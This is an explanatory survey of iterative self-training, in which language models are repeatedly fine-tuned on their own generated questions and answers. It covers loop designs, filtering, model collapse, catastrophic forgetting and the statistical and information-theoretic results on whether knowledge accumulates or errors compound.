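# Training a language model repeatedly on its own questions and answers: does knowledge accumulate or do errors compound?

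## How the loop works and the choices that decide its course

In iterative self-training, a language model writes training material, a developer trains the model on it, and the updated model writes the next batch. In the question-and-answer form, the material consists of questions and the model's own answers to them. Each cycle is called a round, and the model that writes the data for a round is its generator. Over many rounds, correct answers might accumulate and make the model more capable, or wrong answers might enter the training data and lead to more wrong answers. Experimenters have reported both outcomes, largely because their designs differ, as Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues argue in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026).

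Training a model on its own output is an older idea than language models. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) traces it to Scudder in 1965 and Yarowsky in 1995, whose methods add machine-labelled examples to a small labelled set. Language models can also write the questions, which the earlier methods could not.

### Models, sampling and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The program produces text by sampling, which means drawing one token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating.

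A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 the less likely one drops to about 1%. Xie and Hu point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that a low temperature strips rare material out of the generated text before the model trains on it.

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights to make a chosen set of texts more probable. In the standard form, the developer minimises the sum of −log p over the tokens of each answer, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. This formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so training makes false answers in the training set more probable in the same way as true ones.

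### One round, step by step

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, for example, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) give the generator only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". From each name, the generator writes a question, some reasoning and a candidate answer.

The next step filters out question-answer pairs unless the generator gives the same answer both when asked the question again without its earlier reasoning and when the question is reworded. Another filter then removes questions that are too easy, because the current model has little left to learn from a pair if all its sampled attempts already match the candidate answer.

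These filters rely on the model's own answers, so some mistakes get through. A mistake the model makes every time passes the first filter, but the second usually removes it because the sampled answers all agree. The dangerous mistake is a wrong answer that the model gives to both wordings at low temperature but not in every sampled attempt. The filters can't distinguish this from a useful hard question.

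*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that filters differently. The model answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The loop keeps only the questions on which roughly half the attempts agree with that label.

The last step is training, and the simplest option is plain fine-tuning on the surviving pairs. Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that match the label. Sick and colleagues use distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's word probabilities. Their teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and only the teacher is given the candidate answer.

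Stripped of these variations, the loop looks like this:

```
M[0] = original model        P[0] = empty data pool

for each round t = 1, 2, ..., N:
    Q    = questions written by M[t-1]
    A    = answers to Q written by M[t-1]
    B    = the pairs from (Q, A) that pass the filter
    P[t] = B                 (replace)
           or P[t-1] + B     (accumulate)
    W    = M[t-1]            (carried weights)
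           or M[0]           (restart)
    M[t] = W after fine-tuning on P[t]
```

The two lines containing "or", for the data pool P and the starting weights W, determine what can pass from one round to the next.

### Four designs

Suppose the filter keeps 1,000 pairs per round, the loop runs for five rounds, and each round trains for one pass over its pool. The final model's training history then varies greatly with the design.

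| Design | Pairs in round 5's pool | Pairs behind the final weights, counting repeats | Times the final weights met a pair from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried weights, replace | 1,000 | 5,000 | once, four rounds earlier |
| Carried weights, accumulate | 5,000 | 15,000 | five times |
| Restart, replace | 1,000 | 1,000 | never |
| Restart, accumulate | 5,000 | 5,000 | once, in the last round |

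With restart and replace, information that entered in round 1 reaches the final model only if every generator in between reproduces it in the training data it writes. What the original model already knew doesn't have to be passed on this way, because every round starts from that model's weights. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) uses this design for mathematics and programming to keep the model from drifting away from its starting point.

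Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, kept the model's weights from one round to the next but replaced the training data each time with 2,000 new solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded the old data because a growing dataset would have made it unclear whether a gain came from the repetition or from more examples.

*EVO-WAM* (2026) carries the model's weights from one round to the next and accumulates data, though its model predicts video and robot actions instead of text. Each update mixes the new data with everything retained from earlier rounds and with the original training set. *LLM2LLM* (2024) also accumulates data but restarts training each round on the growing pool. A separate teacher model writes the additions, so the model is not learning from itself.

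Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pairs in round 1 are wrong. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, the wrong pairs leave the pool after one round and survive only if the trained model repeats them. If the data accumulates, they stay in the pool along with the correct pairs unless someone runs a better filter over the old data. If each round also starts from the previous round's weights, the final model has trained on the wrong pairs five times.

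Neither restarting each round from the original model nor continuing from the previous round's weights is consistently better. In *LLM2LLM*, restarting beat continuing by up to 9% in accuracy, which the paper attributes to overfitting on a small seed set. *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) found that continuing worked better on problems that combine images and text. Singh and colleagues report that the two did about equally well on the trained task, but restarting transferred much better to other tasks. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that when they trained models to prefer their own outputs, personality traits could grow round after round with continued training but mostly stopped growing with restarts.

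Restarting from the initial weights need not erase progress, because the training text can carry it. In *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), a student reset to its initial weights still improved when trained on answers from an already improved generator.

The theoretical literature also uses "accumulate" in a second sense, which can mislead. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) analyses a pool that begins with real data and keeps it, even as the real data's share of the pool shrinks towards zero. The pool in the algorithm above starts empty, so keeping all the model's old answers does not provide the same safeguard as keeping human text.

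### What can enter from outside

Loops also differ in what they receive from outside the model. A closed loop receives only a few topic names and the instructions in the prompt. In a document-fed loop, the model writes its questions and answers from supplied texts. An externally checked loop tests the answers in a way that does not rely on the model's own judgement, such as by running a program.

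Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, express the difference in terms of mutual information, I(X; Z), which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let X be the facts or task of interest and Z<sub>t</sub> the model after round t. In a closed loop, everything in the next model comes from the current one plus random noise, so

I(X; Z<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ I(X; Z<sub>t</sub>).

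If a signal S enters from outside, the limit rises:

I(X; Z<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ I(X; Z<sub>t</sub>) + I(X; S | Z<sub>t</sub>),

where the last term is whatever S reveals about X that the model did not already contain.

The inequality limits the information held in the weights, but test scores also depend on how well the model can access that information. The inequality therefore doesn't establish Li and colleagues' further claim that performance in a closed loop degrades in practice. Sick and colleagues' loop is closed in nearly every respect, yet it raised a small Google model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 10.2 points.

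The outside sources also differ in what they can add. A document can supply a date or a name that isn't stored in the model's weights. *SPICE* (2025) relies on this by having the model build tasks from a large collection of documents in one role and solve them in another. The model may still misread the document.

A pass/fail check adds at most one bit of information per answer. It can pick the right answer out of several that the model proposes, but it cannot supply one that the model never proposes. An interpreter, the program that executes code, provides more information when it computes the answer itself, as it does in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) for tasks that the model invents. But running code cannot establish historical facts, such as who signed a treaty.

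A check also has to stay fixed, because training a judge on its own verdicts creates another closed loop. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that they trained repeatedly in this way while the answers under review stayed the same. It grew stricter with each iteration until it rejected nearly everything.

### Four outcomes that look alike on a test

If a model's score changes after several rounds, the model may have learned new facts, become better at retrieving facts it already stored, lost old facts, or learned false answers. More than one of these can happen in the same run, and a single accuracy figure can't distinguish them.

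The basic test is the closed-book question, which the model must answer without documents or search. To show that a fact is new, the experimenter must also ask the original model. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) make sure the facts are new by inventing them, for example a metal that melts when cooled. The original model scored 4% on such questions under lenient marking and 91% with the fact in its prompt. These scores give a floor and a ceiling for the results of training.

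Easier retrieval is the outcome people most often mistake for new knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test whether a model has stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact and asking it to supply the fact. They then test recall with differently worded questions, some of them reversed (asking who did something instead of what that person did). Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without a reasoning step. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model ranks the correct answer above every wrong one but fails to produce it in 1,000 attempts. A closed loop could therefore raise scores substantially by making stored facts easier to recall, without adding new ones.

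*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) applies a comparable test to skills by comparing the trained model with what the original model can achieve in many attempts. If the original can match the trained model given enough attempts, training has made rare successes common but has not created new ones.

Checking for lost facts requires a retention test, which repeats the same questions about facts from round 1 after every later round. A drop in accuracy does not prove that the model has lost a fact entirely, because the fact may still affect the probabilities the model assigns.

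Detecting false answers requires an answer key from outside the loop. Agreement among the model's own samples can't replace it, because agreement rises just as readily when the model converges on a wrong answer.

Two other common measures describe text better than they describe knowledge. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per token, usually measured on a fixed set of human text. A rise means the model predicts that text less well, but it doesn't show which facts were affected. Perplexity can be misleadingly low when measured on a model's own output. Roe and colleagues note that repetitive text scores well because it is easy to predict.

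Diversity measures count distinct word sequences or gauge how much outputs overlap. Wang and colleagues tracked two such measures over 15 rounds of a self-training system called R-Zero. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and later declined, while the diversity measures fluctuated without signalling the decline. Nakamura and colleagues also found no consistent link between diversity and task scores.

### Model collapse and catastrophic forgetting

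Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare content, and later of quality, when models train on earlier models' output. Researchers often use the term more loosely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions, some of them conflicting, across 28 papers.

The loop can lose knowledge when it samples its training data. If one question-answer pair in a thousand concerns a rare subject, a random batch of 1,000 pairs has about a 37% chance of missing that subject entirely. A model trained from scratch on that batch alone learns nothing about the subject and cannot include it in the next batch. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, many prominent collapse studies assume something close to this, deleting all earlier data and training each model only on its predecessor's output. A fine-tuning loop should lose less, because the model's starting weights already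 hold much of the knowledge missing from the batch.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skill caused by training on something new. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites work on it by McCloskey and Cohen from 1989. It happens because the same weights serve many facts, so an update that fits a new fact can disturb the others.

Training can make a model forget earlier facts even when the new data has no errors and comes from a different model. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty invented facts, one after another, using text written by another model. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if each fact had been presented as a repeated statement, and 46% if it had been presented through varied restatements and examples. So the form of the new data, and not only its content, affects how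 much an update damages earlier knowledge.

Knowledge can go missing because the sequence of updates damaged it or because the generated text no longer contained it. One way to find out which happened is to train a fresh copy of the original model on the data from all rounds, mixed together. If the missing knowledge comes back, the updates had damaged it; otherwise, the text had lost it. Restarting from the original model each round keeps forgetting from building up in the weights, but it doesn't restore what the pool of questions and answers has already lost.

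Sanati and colleagues prefer a single, wider definition, the loss of predictive information during an update, which also covers models trained on their own output. The narrower terms are more useful for choosing a remedy, though one problem can turn into the other when each round starts from the previous round's weights. A fact that the model forgets in round 3 will probably not appear among the questions it writes in round 4. If the developer replaces the data each round, restarting later from the original model will restore that fact only if the original model already had it.

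## What statistical theory predicts when a model is refitted to its own samples

Theorists usually replace the language model with a model simple enough to solve exactly, such as a bell curve, a table of frequencies or a straight-line fit. Each round draws samples from the current model and refits it to them. These simple models don't interpret questions or reason, so any degradation comes from sampling alone.

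### Refitting a normal distribution

A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a mean μ and a variance σ², which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose we draw n samples from it in one round, and the next model is the normal distribution that makes those samples most probable. This is maximum likelihood, the same principle as minimising −log p in fine-tuning. The new mean m is the samples' average, and the new variance s² is their average squared distance from m.

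For any set of samples x<sub>1</sub>, ..., x<sub>n</sub>,

average of (x<sub>i</sub> − μ)² = s² + (m − μ)².

The left side has expected value σ². The average of n independent draws misses μ by an expected squared distance of σ²/n. Therefore

E[s²] = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ².

The fitted variance tends to be too small because it is measured around the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. Each round starts from the variance fitted in the previous one, so with n samples a round and an original variance of σ², the expected variance after t rounds is (1 − 1/n)<sup>t</sup>σ². With 100 samples a round, it halves in about 69 rounds.

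The mean also drifts. Each round moves it by a random step whose expected square is the current variance divided by n, and it has no tendency to return to its original value. After t rounds, the expected squared drift is σ²[1 − (1 − 1/n)<sup>t</sup>], which equals the variance the model has lost. In the long run, the model's distribution shrinks to a single random point, on average no closer to the original mean than a single draw from the original data. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* likewise finds that the drifting mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the lost information.

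Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, one round of each would leave 75% of the starting variance. The average over all runs stays constant because a few runs reach very large variance, while in almost every run the variance shrinks.

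The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to n, according to their bound. With 1,000 samples a round and plain maximum likelihood, five rounds reduce the expected variance by only 0.5%, but rare content can disappear much faster.

### Losing a rare fact

Suppose the model is a table that gives each fact a probability. Each round draws n statements from the table, and the next table uses the frequencies in that sample as its probabilities. A fact with probability 1/n appears once per sample on average. For large n, the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives the 37% chance (e<sup>−1</sup>) mentioned earlier that the fact doesn't appear. If it doesn't appear, its probability in the next table is zero, so it can never return.

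If the fact does appear, say k times, it will appear k times on average in the following round. Each copy starts its own line of descent, and the fact disappears when every line has died out. Let q<sub>t</sub> be the chance that this has happened after t rounds. Given k copies in the first round, all k lines die out in the remaining t − 1 rounds with probability q<sub>t−1</sub> multiplied by itself k times. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

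q<sub>t</sub> = exp(q<sub>t−1</sub> − 1), starting from q<sub>0</sub> = 0.

| Rounds | Chance of losing a fact that averages one copy | Average copies of such a fact if it survives | Chance of losing a fact that averages ten copies at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 63% | 2.7 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 73% | 3.7 | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 6.3 | 18% |

As some facts disappear from the samples, the surviving ones appear more often. Of 1,000 equally rare facts, about 270 remain after five rounds, with an average of nearly four copies each. These are all still true, so a model that answered only the questions it still writes would get every one right.

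The calculation is exact if the number of samples per round follows a Poisson distribution, and a close approximation if the number is fixed. More generally, Suresh and colleagues show that the time until a word disappears grows about linearly with its count in the original data. A developer who generates ten times as many questions per round therefore cuts the loss over five rounds from 73% to 4%.

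These figures assume that each round's data replaces the previous round's, that sampling uses temperature 1, and that each new model is estimated only from the frequencies in the latest batch. The third assumption does not hold for a fine-tuned language model, because its starting weights may already encode the fact.

The calculation most closely resembles a loop with restart and replace in which a document supplied the fact in round 1. Even in that loop, a real model may fail to learn a fact from one copy, or may write about some facts more often than they appeared in its training data. The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

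If the data accumulates, a fact that makes it into the first batch stays in the pool, so the chance of losing it stays at 37% instead of climbing to 73%. Keeping only recent data helps less. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) simulated models that each trained on the output of the last few models. Using output from more of those models delayed total collapse but didn't prevent it.

### Why accumulation limits the error

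Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare the two data policies in linear regression, which predicts a number by weighting and adding d inputs. The first batch has T real examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². Each later round keeps the same inputs, labels them with the current model's predictions plus new noise of the same size, and fits again. The first fit has an expected error of

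C = σ²d / (T − d − 1),

where error means the squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones.

When each round's data replace the previous round's, each new fit equals the previous fit plus a fresh random error. These errors are independent, so their expected squares add up to nC after n rounds, where C is the expected squared error added in one round. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had proved this earlier.

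Under accumulate, the pool holds n batches with identical inputs, so the overall fit is the average of the fits to the separate batches. The n − 1 older batches together give the previous fit, and the new batch adds its random error with a weight of only 1/n. Its expected square is therefore C/n², and the total is

C(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) < C × π²/6 ≈ 1.645C.

To check whether accumulation does better only because it trains on more data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a policy that discards the old data but makes batch n as large as the accumulated pool would be. Round n then adds C/n to the error, so the total grows only logarithmically but has no upper limit.

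| Rounds | Replace | Replace, with growing batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00C | 1.00C | 1.00C |
| 5 | 5.00C | 2.28C | 1.46C |
| 10 | 10.00C | 2.93C | 1.55C |
| 100 | 100.00C | 5.19C | 1.63C |

Keeping the old data therefore both enlarges the pool and holds each new fit near the earlier ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the comparison to inputs that change between rounds. It also extends the conclusion from averages to individual runs. With probability one, the error diverges when each round's samples replace the old data, and collapse doesn't occur when they are added to it.

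### What the bound leaves open

Accumulation limits the damage but produces no improvement. In the regression model, every round after the first adds some error. Other toy models have similar limits. Turgeman and Tirer's *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for a normal distribution, the squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times its initial value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) concludes that accumulating too much generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

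The proof also relies on a first batch of real data, which a closed question-and-answer loop lacks. In such a loop, the same algebra only bounds how far later models drift from the original model's answers, including its wrong ones.

The regression model also leaves out systematic mistakes. Its noise averages zero and is independent from round to round, so averaging over a large pool suppresses it. A wrong answer that a language model gives in every round doesn't cancel this way. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish random disagreement, which tends to cancel during training, from bias, which accumulates.

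A bounded average error can also hide missing detail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on accumulated pictures of faces, the error rose much more slowly than when new pictures replaced the old ones, but the generated faces still lost glasses and accessories. The theorem rules out collapse in the sense of unlimited growth in error, but not under every one of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues counted, and a model can still lose rare content.

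### Mixing in fresh real data

Reaching a lower error than the first fit takes new evidence. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a frequency table that predicts the next token. In each round, a share r of the n new samples comes from the true distribution and the rest from the current model, with no labels to tell them apart. The new data replaces the old. Let R<sub>t</sub> be the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones after round t. If the first, fully real batch also has n samples, then

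R<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>0</sub> + (1 − 1/n)(1 − r)² R<sub>t−1</sub>.

The first term is new sampling noise, and the second is inherited error, which the real data shrinks. The error settles where the two sides balance:

R<sub>∞</sub> = R<sub>0</sub> / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − r)²].

With 1,000 samples a round and no real data, the error levels off at 1,000 times R<sub>0</sub>. A real share of 1% lowers that to 48 times, 10% to 5.2 times and 50% to 1.3 times. A small share of real data therefore removes most of the error, but with batches of constant size the model never beats its first fit. At a 1% share the error stops growing, but few developers would accept a model with 48 times the error of the first. This may account for part of the disagreement with *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), which cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data are insufficient.

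If the batches grow without limit, the sampling noise fades and any constant share of real data brings the error to zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that even a shrinking share can be enough, for example 1/t in round t with batches that grow as t². The developer still needs more fresh real samples every round, because their number in round t is about t² × 1/t = t.

Keeping the samples from every round can have the same effect as growing the batches. Turgeman and Tirer put real and generated samples into one growing pool, again without labels, and refit a normal distribution to the whole pool. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by that batch's share of the pool. The model recovers the true distribution if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. With equal batches, the new batch's share of the pool falls as 1/t. The condition then holds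 if the real share is constant or falls as slowly as 1/ln t, but not if it falls as 1/√t.

Recovery can still be impractically slow. When real samples make up more than half of each new batch, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, as it would with purely real data. At a real share of 10%, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 1% it takes about 10<sup>15</sup> times as much.

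The error can also rise before it falls. With 20 real samples at the start and 10 mixed samples added each round, the error first rises by 25% if the mix is 10% real, and by 62% if it is 1% real. An experiment stopped too early would therefore appear to show the loop failing, even though the theory guarantees eventual recovery. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixed pools. Every pool that contained real images produced a better model than the first, but when generated images made up most of the pool, the improvement eventually stopped, contrary to the theory for the normal distribution.

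Other work suggests that outside data is valuable beyond these toy models. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, shows that the long-run behaviour is qualitatively different once an external source contributes any samples. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) studies accumulated mixtures for general data distributions and generators.

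Training again on old real data doesn't have the same effect as adding fresh data. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove this for a single round in which the second dataset depends only on the first and on a known random process. Averaging any model trained on the second dataset over all the datasets the process could have produced gives a model that uses only the first dataset and does at least as well. The proof requires the loss to be a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters, which it generally isn't for neural networks. It also shows only that some equally good use of the first dataset exists, so a second round may still improve on a first round that used its data poorly.

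### Telling valid statements from recycled ones

A loop can get more than frequencies wrong. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies whether a generator can keep producing new and valid statements when its own earlier output, including mistakes, returns among its examples. In the paper's game, an opponent picks a hidden language (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known collection and reveals one example per turn. From some turn onwards, the generator must produce only valid strings that it hasn't yet seen. With replay, the opponent may also present anything the generator produced earlier.

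Replay does no harm when some fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the collection. The generator ignores examples that match its own past output, and at the start it limits what it produces so that it still receives enough genuine examples despite the recycled ones. It needs no more examples than it would without replay.

When the required number may differ from one language to another, replay can make success impossible, even for a countable collection (one whose members can form a numbered list). For every countable collection, but not for some larger ones, generators can still meet the weaker goal of eventually succeeding when every valid string appears at some point in the stream. If the generator must name an entire language each turn instead of a single string, and the opponent can replay any string from the languages already named, the generator can fail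 even when the collection is finite.

Once the generator has produced a string, the string's appearance in the examples no longer proves that it is valid, because it could be either a genuine example or a replayed mistake. A developer who logs the model's output cannot solve this by deleting every match, because that would remove true statements along with false ones.

These are worst-case results. The opponent chooses the order of the examples, and the generator has unlimited computing power. The impossibility proofs therefore don't mean that an ordinary training loop will fail. The positive results also don't apply to a closed loop, because the generator in this game needs genuine examples from outside.

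### Can a closed loop add information?

The argument from information theory is broader than any of these models. It rests on the limit already given for closed loops, I(X; Z<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ I(X; Z<sub>t</sub>), which is called the data-processing inequality. The proof is short. What the old and new models together reveal about X can be split up in two ways:

I(X; Z<sub>t</sub>) + I(X; Z<sub>t+1</sub> | Z<sub>t</sub>) = I(X; Z<sub>t+1</sub>) + I(X; Z<sub>t</sub> | Z<sub>t+1</sub>).

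In a closed loop the second term on the left is zero, because the new model is made from only the old one and random noise independent of X. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

A model therefore cannot learn an independent fact about the world from text it generated itself. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and the model has no information about the result. The model could write a thousand questions about the toss, answer "heads" each time and train until it was almost certain, but it would still have a 50% chance of being right. The same applies to an unseen election result or to one of the invented facts that O'Neill and colleagues used.

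The inequality permits equality, so a loop can in principle keep everything it started with. Li and colleagues argue that finite samples and imperfect training make some loss unavoidable in practice, but their derivation assumes that each model passes only generated data to the next. A fine-tuning loop also passes on all the weights of either the latest model or the original. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, therefore treat the inequality as an upper limit, which doesn't determine how close a particular method gets to it.

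That limit leaves a lot of room for improvement, because mutual information doesn't measure the computation needed to use what a model stores. Suppose a model stores the year a bridge opened and the year its architect was born. It can compute the architect's age at the opening, write the result as a question-answer pair and train on it. This adds no information about the world, since the weights already held both years. But the model may now answer immediately a question that used to require recalling two facts and subtracting.

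The inequality is even less restrictive in mathematics. An observer with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about the answer to an arithmetic problem, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess without training on human games. By the usual measures, its training added almost no information, because a short program containing the rules and the learning method determines the outcome. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

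Extra computation doesn't always produce anything learnable. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after a simple rule had updated it 48 times. The models quickly mastered one rule, made no progress on another and kept improving with more training on a third. AlphaZero also had an advantage over many question-and-answer loops, because the rules of chess determined who had won regardless of how the program assessed the game.

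Easier retrieval is also consistent with the inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text. A reader with unlimited computing power can recover the plain text from the encrypted one, so both contain the same information in the standard sense, but a human reader can learn much more from the plain text. A loop that makes stored facts easier to recall similarly makes information more usable without adding any.

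Whether a loop uses this room depends on its training data. Zenil and colleagues point out that a model does not change if it exactly reproduces its own output distribution. A departure from that distribution can make the model better or worse. Wrong deductions enter the training data as easily as sound ones unless something, such as a filter for wrong answers, favours the sound ones.

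## What theory predicts when a model checks its own answers

Suppose a model usually answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. In round 1 it writes that question and gives that answer. The filter gives the same model a reworded version of the question, gets "Sydney" again and keeps the pair. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of "Sydney", so in round 2 the model is more likely both to make the mistake and to confirm it.

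A mistake the model makes only occasionally tends to disappear. The second answer differs from the first, the filter drops the question-answer pair, and fine-tuning on the remaining pairs moves probability to other answers. How a self-check affects accuracy therefore depends on how consistently the model makes its initial mistakes.

### How a filter changes the odds

Let a be the share of generated answers that are right. The filter passes right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Of all the answers, a share aφ is right and passes, and a share (1 − a)ψ is wrong and passes. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of a right answer in the training data:

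odds after filtering = a/(1 − a) × φ/ψ.

Accuracy depends only on the ratio φ/ψ. A filter that passes 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones cleans the data as well as one that passes 90% and 30%, but it leaves a tenth as much to train on.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its check passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 540 right and 120 wrong ones, so the training data is 82% correct. If the next model matches that accuracy and the pass rates stay the same, another round produces data that is 93% correct.

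Both of those conditions are optimistic. A filter often drops whole questions, and dropping the hard ones makes the data more accurate without teaching the model to answer them. A wrong answer also becomes more likely to pass with each round, because the filter removes the easily caught mistakes first.

In a second illustration, the model again starts with 60% of its answers right, but 25% are unstable errors and 15% are confident errors. Right answers pass with probability 0.9, unstable errors with probability 0.1, and confident errors with probability 0.95.

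| After round | Right answers | Unstable errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 76.3% | 3.5% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 0.4% | 21.7% |
| 3 | 77.2% | under 0.1% | 22.7% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| 19 | 58.9% | 0.0% | 41.1% |

Accuracy rises by 16 points in the first round, while confident errors grow from 15% to 20% of all answers. By round 3, nearly every remaining error is a confident one, so there is almost nothing left that the filter can catch. Calculated over all wrong answers, φ/ψ falls from 2.1 in the first round to 1.1 in the second and just below 1 in the third, even though the pass rate for each type of answer stays the same.

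The later decline depends on confident errors passing the check slightly more often than right answers (0.95 versus 0.9). This can happen if, for example, the model repeats a common misconception every time but reaches some right answers only through long, error-prone reasoning. If the pass rates were equal, accuracy would level off at 80%, but the errors would be just as entrenched.

Some loops measure agreement more strictly. In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) keep a question only if the most common answer leads the runner-up by a set ratio. When votes split 45% to 40%, a fresh batch of samples could reverse the label. The rule removes many of these unstable errors, but it keeps wrong answers that have a large lead.

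A theorem in *UCoder* (2025) shows what it would take for agreement to be enough. The model writes n candidate programs, a computer runs them on the same tests, and the loop keeps the largest group with identical outputs. If two wrong programs agree on any one test with probability at most p, that group is correct with probability at least

1 − δ − n²p<sup>T</sup>,

where T is the number of tests and δ is the chance that the model wrote too few correct programs. With 100 candidates and p = 0.5, 20 tests bring the last term below 1%. But raising p to the power T treats the tests as independent. Two programs built on the same misreading of the task agree on every test, however many there are.

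A developer can also weaken the cycle at the training step. In the loop that Sick and colleagues built, the teacher receives the candidate answer only as a hint and may still reason its way to a different one. The teacher's averaged weights also keep a single bad batch from changing the training targets at once, but an error that recurs in batch after batch still affects them.

### Sharpening

The calculation so far treats the filter as given. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain why a model's own judgement might favour right answers, and what training on that judgement does. The training moves probability towards answers the model already rates highly, which they call sharpening. The rating can be a majority vote or a score the model gives when prompted as a judge, but their theory uses the simplest version, the log-probability of the whole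 answer.

A model may need training to give its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way, and starts with B 60% of the time but then splits evenly between two endings. The most probable complete answer begins with A and has a probability of 40%, while the two that begin with B have 30% each. A model that always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding) starts with B, so it misses the most probable answer. Finding that answer can be computationally intractable in the worst case, while scoring a given answer is easy. Once an answer has more than half of the probability, greedy decoding is certain to find it, so training only has to raise the most probable answer above 50%.

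One training method rewards answers according to their log-probability and penalises departures from the original model. At one setting of the penalty, training would ideally square each answer's probability, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. An answer at 60%, with a single rival at 40%, would rise to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If the right answer started at 40%, it would fall to 31%, 16% and then 4%.

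Suppose a model initially gives the right answer with 60% probability on 70 questions out of 100, and with 40% probability on the other 30, where a wrong answer is more likely. Average accuracy starts at 54% and rises every round towards 70%, but the model also becomes almost certain of a wrong answer on 30 questions. Sharpening on log-probability can raise accuracy no higher than the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was initially right.

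The cost depends on how often the model already produces its top answer. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient,

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the top answer).

If the top answer has a probability of 1% on every question, C is 100. In the worst case, any method that works only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Sampling many answers, keeping the highest-rated ones and fine-tuning on them comes close to this limit. A method that explores unlikely answers can do better for some classes of model, but its target is still the model's own top answer.

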